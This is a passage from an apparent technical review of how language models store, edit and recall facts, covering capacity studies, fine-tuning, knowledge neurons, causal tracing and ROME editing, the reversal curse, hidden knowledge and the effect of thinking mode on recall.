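| Five wordings, same order | 41 |
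| One wording, five orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6 |

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography of each person, a classifier could identify the employer only just before the text named it. The model had tied the employer to the whole preceding passage, including details such as birth date and university, but a question supplies only the name. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could identify almost every attribute as soon as the name appeared.

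When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Training on Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the biographies. Mixing questions about half of the people into pre-training also worked, giving 86.6 percent accuracy on the other half even when each person had only one biography.

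Bits per parameter can therefore overstate what a model can tell a user. In the 2024 capacity study, models trained on fixed wording still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, though such knowledge is almost impossible to extract by asking questions. With varied wording, nearly all of the stored knowledge was usable. Web text describes famous people in many ways and obscure ones in few, so long-tail facts may have both too little repetition and too little variety. The celebrity effect should partly make up for the lack of variety.

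### More repetition, more facts or more parameters

Adding training data can mean repeating the same facts more often or including more different facts, and the two have opposite effects on a model of fixed size.

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. Each fact appeared exactly once in each pass through the training data. The researchers then gave a model a subject and relation from the training set and counted its answer as an error if the graph did not list it for that subject and relation.

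Larger models made fewer errors, and so did models trained for more passes over the data. Errors came close to the minimum for a given model size only after at least 20 passes. For the same model size and number of passes, models made more errors when the training set had ten times as many facts. In ordinary pre-training, adding text usually lowers the loss, probably because new text repeats old facts and patterns. The knowledge graph repeats little, so a larger training set mostly adds more facts to memorise.

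Reducing the error rate to 5 percent required models about ten times larger than the size usually recommended for making the best use of computing power. Lack of storage capacity is unlikely to be the main reason. The largest model had about 250 parameters for each fact in the smallest training set, enough to store some 500 bits at 2 bits per parameter, while a fact averaged about 13 tokens. After 200 passes through the data, it still got about 5 percent wrong.

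Some of those errors came from the random choice of tokens. When the model always chose the most likely token, its error rate fell to about 1.5 percent, but it gave fewer of the correct answers to questions with several. Long training also made models worse at guessing facts outside the training set, and no model got more than half of those right.

In the biography experiments, going from 100 to 1,000 exposures about doubles what a model can store, whereas a model with ten times the parameters stores about ten times as much at either exposure level. Repetition matters far more when exposures are few. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models reliably memorised almost nothing in fewer than 35 passes.

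Spacing matters too, because a model forgets between exposures. Chang and colleagues extended their forgetting curves to estimate when a model would lose everything it had gained from seeing a fact. They argue that if the gaps between exposures are longer than this, the model will never learn the fact, however long it trains on similar text. This "learnability threshold" is extrapolated from at most ten exposures, so it supports the general idea better than it supports any particular interval.

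Two of their other results suggest ways to slow forgetting. Repeating a passage word for word at first raised the probability of the right answer more than paraphrasing it, but the model forgot it faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had about the same effect. Training on 128 sequences at a time instead of 2,048 shortened the estimated threshold by a factor of dozens.

Later training also affects whether a model retains a fact. Lu and colleagues trained a model on who wrote which books, and it memorised 76 percent of these facts. They then trained it on the longitudes of companies, and by the end it could reproduce none of the facts about books. Pre-training mixes subjects instead of switching abruptly between them, so the losses there should be smaller. But a rare fact that appears only early in training could be forgotten in the same way.

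### Adding facts by fine-tuning

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding missing facts after pre-training, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions based on Wikidata. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts and some random sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

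The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and learning them made its other answers worse. Across all the fine-tuning runs, test accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model had learned so far, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation.

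The next table compares models that were each fine-tuned on only one kind of fact. "Early" means training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, and "late" means it stopped after 50 passes. The last two columns cover only test questions that the original model always got right when it gave its most likely answer.

| Most likely answer before fine-tuning | All questions, early (%) | All questions, late (%) | Well-known facts, early (%) | Well-known facts, late (%) |
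|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Never right, but some random samples were | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right, and no sample was | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 fine-tuning passes over facts it did not know, the model failed on nearly half the questions it had once answered reliably. Stopping early avoided most of this damage, largely because the model had not yet learned many of the new facts. Removing the unknown facts from the fine-tuning set also worked. The best training examples were facts the model sometimes got right, which suggests that fine-tuning helps most by making it easier for the model to produce facts it already knows but recalls inconsistently.

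Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pre-training and learn to use them in fine-tuning. The evidence supports this for ordinary fine-tuning, although some of the "unknown" facts may have been stored already, since a model can fail 170 times to produce a fact that its weights hold. In later experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, new facts mainly damaged similar old ones. These experiments suggest why the harm occurs and how to prevent most of it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that a newly learned answer becomes more likely even in contexts where it is irrelevant.

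Limited storage capacity probably does not explain why fine-tuning adds facts so slowly. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least 2 bits of random text per adapter parameter, about the same as Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts learned in pre-training.

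## Experiments on model internals: where facts are stored and how they are read out

To find where a model stores facts, researchers block or overwrite some of its internal numbers while it answers a question and check whether the answer changes. Capacity experiments measure only how much a model has stored.

### One question, layer by layer

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and treat each word as one token. Every layer adds something to each token's list of numbers:

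$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here a "layer" is an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. $x^{\ell}$ is a token's list after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what attention adds from this token and earlier ones, and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward sublayer adds. The model predicts the next word from the list at the last token, "of". That list starts with no information about the tower, so attention has to add it from earlier tokens.

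Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how this happens. In the early layers, attention combines "Eiffel" with "Tower", and feed-forward layers add associated information, such as Paris and France, to the list at "Tower". Meanwhile, attention adds information to the list at "of" indicating that the next word should be a city. In later layers, attention at "of" extracts the matching attribute, Paris, from the list at "Tower".

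The researchers tested this account on two open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

In the first experiment, stopping the last token from drawing on the subject's name for several consecutive middle or upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Stopping it from drawing on the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop at earlier layers. This suggests that the last token receives information about the question before information about the subject.

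To see what the subject's list contained, the researchers applied the model's final prediction step to it early, which turned the list into a ranking of words. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to almost half. Cancelling the output of ten early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

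In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was the top word in what attention added at the last token in at least one layer. The answer's average rank in the subject's list was about 1,000, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In about 30 percent of these cases, the weights of an attention component themselves linked the subject to the answer, which suggests that attention layers store some facts too.

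The account is incomplete, because nearly a third of the prompts showed no such extraction by attention. Turning internal lists into words is also only approximate, especially in early layers.

### How a feed-forward layer can act as a memory

The idea that feed-forward layers supply the facts comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

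$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_{i} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

$x$ is the token's current list, and $K$ and $V$ are two tables of weights. Row $i$ of $K$ is a key, $k_i$, and row $i$ of $V$ is its value, $v_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the list matches the key, and $f$ typically turns negative products into zero. The layer therefore adds up the values whose keys match, giving better matches more weight. In an idealised case, one key would match "Eiffel Tower" and its value would make "Paris" more likely. Researchers call each key-value pair a neuron.

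The study used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers picked 160 keys at random and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's texts. In the lower layers, the texts often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

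The researchers then turned each value into a ranking of words. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of values had a top word that matched the next word of the text that most activated their key. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004 percent, so the link is real, but most values do not simply predict one word. In at least 68 percent of cases, a layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and the layer's prediction came from combining them.

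These patterns are mostly phrases and topics, not facts about particular people or places. The experiment shows a mechanism that could store facts, but it does not show that a given fact has its own neuron. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes a less localised version of this mechanism, in which a feed-forward layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature and then retrieves "plays basketball". Both the feature and the fact are directions, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. The interference account also treats facts this way.

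### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base, which has 36,864 neurons. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{score}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

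Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, $P$ is the probability of the right answer at a given activation, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. To exclude neurons that respond to grammar or phrasing, the researchers kept only those that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact.

The selection left about four neurons per fact, but the researchers had adjusted the cut-off to leave between two and five, so this number is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by 1.5 percent. The selected neurons clearly matter, but most of the probability remained when they were set to zero.

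These neurons also respond to more than the names in a sentence. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but hardly at all to a sentence about travel that mentioned both places without calling Dublin the capital.

Dai and colleagues then tried to replace facts by changing these neurons' values. The model's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases and became the intended answer in 34.4 percent. Changing random neurons never produced the intended answer.

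Later studies cast doubt on the idea that these neurons store particular facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found neurons for grammar in the same upper layers of BERT. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that some facts have no fixed set of neurons, and proposes that the neurons involved depend on how the question is worded.

In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a similar search on 20 prompts kept returning the same neurons for unrelated facts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons came from a group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Disabling such neurons improved factual recall by 8 percentage points, so a neuron can score high because it influences the output in general, rather than because it stores a fact.

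### Causal tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through a model three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers record all the internal lists. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial lists for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one list, at one token and one layer, to its clean version. The effect of that list is

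$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward layers' output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention layers' output recovered only 1.6. The researchers inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

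To test this, they tried to rewrite facts in one such layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the average key that the name produces in 50 short random contexts, $k_*$. It then searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. The edited matrix is

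$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and helps limit damage to other memories.

The researchers tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new false answer than to the true one, for the original wording and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more likely for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

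| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning also inserted the false answer reliably, but the answer often spread to similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided this, and it worked best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that those layers store facts.

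### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

Tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's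 probability.

ROME's high success rate partly explains the weak relationship. Its average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and several other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts. In these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variance and tracing never added more than 3.2 points, so the objection seems sound.

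Their explanation is that tracing finds where information about the answer is present while the model runs, whereas editing finds where a change can override it. An edit to one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. ROME's success therefore does not show that the original fact was stored in the edited layer, although the tracing evidence about the end of the subject's name still stands.

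### What edits do to related facts

Edits to a language model are less predictable than edits to a database. Changing a database record leaves unrelated records alone, and a well-designed database can update whatever depends on it. Meng and colleagues found that ROME changes a fact in one direction only. If ROME changes the model's answer about where the Space Needle is, the model still gives its old answer about which landmark Seattle is known for, and changing that answer takes a second edit.

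An edited model can also generate made-up details that fit the edit. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, neither of which the edit had specified. The edit left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged, whereas some other editing methods caused the model to describe him as a medical scientist or a biologist.

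A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for this and found that leading editing methods often fail to update related facts. Edits can also alter facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between facts inside the model, which may not match the connections a person would make.

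### Single neurons or many layers?

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for precise localisation. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that each respond to one person, place or organisation, whatever the prompt asks about it. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

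The researchers then multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3. On a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is the model's recall for an unfamiliar name, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. Multiplying by a negative number is a stronger test than switching a neuron off, because it reverses the neuron's signal and may push the model away from the entity.

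They also replaced names in questions with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The start of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, so 63.3 percent may be too high.

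Obama's neuron also responded to most misspellings of his name, so it seems to represent him rather than a particular spelling. Some entities share a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. The causal effects were weaker in the other models tested, including Llama, Mistral and OLMo.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, reached a different conclusion after testing 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name and gave the others internal data from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in place of hers. They then searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but no longer did so if any one layer was removed from the set.

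These sets averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial token lists as a step, and many skipped layers. In about 80 percent of cases, the researchers found a second set that also worked, usually longer and extending deeper into the network. This could explain why tracing does not predict where edits work, since an edit might succeed at any step the answer depends on.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers, with backups. The evidence for several processing steps is good, but a layer may be necessary only because it converts information into a usable form, not because it stores part of the fact. The backup routes appeared under artificial conditions, and the researchers do not know whether models use them in normal operation.

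The two studies are compatible if a single neuron can help identify Obama while many layers supply the facts about him. This would also fit *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which found that early feed-forward layers matter most for recall in GPT-type models but attention matters more in Qwen-type models. A feed-forward neuron in Qwen could identify a person even if attention layers hold much of the information about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, notes that transformers can hold the same information in many components, so finding the most influential one does not rule out copies elsewhere.

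### What carries over to closed chat assistants

All these experiments require access to a model's internals. The developer of a closed assistant can run them, but outsiders can only extrapolate from open models. The models tested had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest assistants probably have, and most of the prompts were short English sentences with one-word answers. Assistants may also write out intermediate reasoning or search the web, which these experiments did not cover.

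If a closed assistant is a transformer, it probably recalls facts in broadly the same way as open models. Training a model to converse need not change how it does this, since Yona and colleagues found nearly the same entity neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B as in the base model. But the details differ even between open models, so outsiders cannot tell which layers of a closed assistant hold a given fact or how many neurons are involved.

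Li has asked successive models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. These answers alone show that Claude could produce facts that GPT-4o did not, but not where Claude stored them or whether GPT-4o had stored some of them and failed to produce them.

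## Facts that a model stores but fails to produce

Outsiders can still test a closed model for facts it stores but fails to produce, because some prompts make recall much easier than others. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models this way, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They concluded that the strongest models have stored nearly all the facts in the test and that most of these models' errors are failures of recall.

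### Testing storage and recall separately

The WikiProfile test contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test encoding by giving the model the Wikipedia text before Paterson's name, which is typically about 100 words long and does not contain the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question at the end of the text.

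Four more questions test recall without the text. Two are direct questions, whose answer comes later in the passage (the bassist), and two are reverse questions, whose answer comes earlier (the band). One question of each kind is worded much like Wikipedia, and the other uses everyday language. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The models answered each question eight times with thinking mode and eight times without it. Another model graded the answers, giving each question the score

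$$g = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}},$$

which leaves out partly correct answers and non-answers. A model encodes a fact if $g$ is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking. It knows the fact if $g$ is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

These definitions sort facts into five profiles. In direct recall, the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking. "Inference" in the table means the model fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts. The figures are percentages of all facts.

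| Model | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Recall failure | Inference | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
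| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, this fell to 11 to 12 percent. GPT-4.1 encoded as many facts as GPT-5 and directly recalled slightly more, so GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 on this test comes entirely from thinking.

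The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would be for a user. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. By this standard, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65 percent of the facts it had encoded, but it passed both direct questions for 83 percent of them.

The encoding figures may also be a little high, because a strong model can sometimes work out an answer from the preceding text. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues removed facts that looked easy to guess and measured encoding with thinking turned off. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so a weak model, at least, can seldom work out the answer from the text.

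### Size and recall in the Gemma models

Encoding failures fall from 85 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23 percent in the largest, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 percent. Calderon and colleagues infer that the larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at accessing them.

However, a model that encodes more facts also has more facts that it can fail to recall. Dividing direct recall by the share of facts encoded corrects for this:

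| Gemma 3 parameters | Encoded (% of all facts) | Directly recalled (% of encoded facts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14 | 6 |
| 4 billion | 43 | 24 |
| 12 billion | 64 | 37 |
| 27 billion | 76 | 47 |

By this measure, recall improves with size. Between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts encoded grew by a factor of 1.8, and the share of encoded facts that the model could recall doubled. This is probably because a model can encode a fact more or less strongly. A larger model may store a fact strongly enough to answer a question about it without the original passage, when a small model can only complete the passage.

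### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern. In the smaller Gemma models, however, much of the difficulty with rare facts came from failing to encode them.

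This changes the explanation for long-tail errors, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues tested older models, which may never have stored many of the rare facts. A current model that gets a similar question wrong may have the right answer in its weights.

Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, but reversing it did. GPT-5 answered direct questions about 83 percent of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions about 74 percent.

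### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a much more extreme version of this problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. For some facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly.

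| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on statements that put a name before its description, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters all failed in this way. The models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem was in using what training had stored.

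The training objective suggests why. To reduce the loss on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model has to raise the probability of the film's title after her name, and raising the probability of her name after the title would not reduce that loss.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33 percent of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers could not see how often each name came first in GPT-4's training text.

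Changing the training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80 percent on a reversed task where Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and certain other phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. The researchers say the curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because some facts appear often but most are rare. Many of the rare facts presumably appear in only one order.

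### What multiple-choice questions add

When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that the models have stored the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one.

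An earlier experiment supports a more limited conclusion. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several chat models on invented facts like Berglund and colleagues' and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where guessing would score 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions and the open scores measure overlap with the correct wording:

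| Order in the training text | Question asks for | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The model could answer the reverse question about name-first facts only when it was given options. But it did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about description-first facts, even though it could answer the same questions without options.

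To find out why, Lin and colleagues had models write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The facts they wrote usually began with a name. A model trained on name-first facts can therefore recall the description of each person among the options in the order it learned. A model trained on description-first facts also starts from the names, but cannot recall the descriptions from them. One such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", although its training text named Uriah Hawthorne.

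A model can pass a reverse multiple-choice question by using a link it stored in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues are right that the model has stored the fact and that the question fails to bring it out, but their results do not show that the model has stored the reverse link. Lin and colleagues' results also show that multiple-choice tests can miss knowledge that an open question would reveal.

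### Hidden knowledge

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test whether it recognises a correct answer that it would not write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected correct and incorrect answers to each question and measured

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

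They calculated $K$ using several methods of scoring an answer. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a simple classifier that takes as input the model's hidden state as it processes the question and answer together. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score.

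"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. It measured knowledge as $K$, the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. Average $K$ was 40 percent higher with an internal score, computed from the model's hidden states, than with the best external score, computed from its output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

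One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The classifier ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so $K$ was 8/8. $K$ was only 3/8 when the answers were ranked by Gemma's probability of writing them.

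In 9 percent of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model had never generated it. This limits how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy reached 32.0 percent when the candidates always included the correct answer.

Ranking answers correctly is a generous definition of knowledge, because a classifier could learn which answers look plausible and rank the correct one first even if the model had not stored the fact. The Volvo example does not rule this out, since the question contains the word "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess and using the model's own wrong answers as the alternatives. The results are good evidence that some knowledge stays hidden, but the size of the gap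 is less certain, and the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.

### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking mode helps models answer questions about a single fact as well as problems that take several steps. In the WikiProfile test, models trained to think used it to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points to the recall of rare facts and 11 to that of popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

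Thinking made models trained to think give the right answer more consistently. Calderon and colleagues therefore ruled out the explanation that thinking helps these models mainly by making their answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason and not trained to, became less consistent.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using models whose thinking mode they could switch on and off. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates. With thinking on, the models were more likely to give at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled that chance in some cases. Thinking did not help more on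 questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning than on simple ones.

The first experiment tested whether extra computation alone could help the model recall facts. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but each additional token gives it another pass through them, and later tokens can use the results. The experiment replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Without thinking, the model answered 20.6 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 45.7 percent of the EntityQuestions correctly. With the filler, these figures rose to 26.2 and 55.4 percent.

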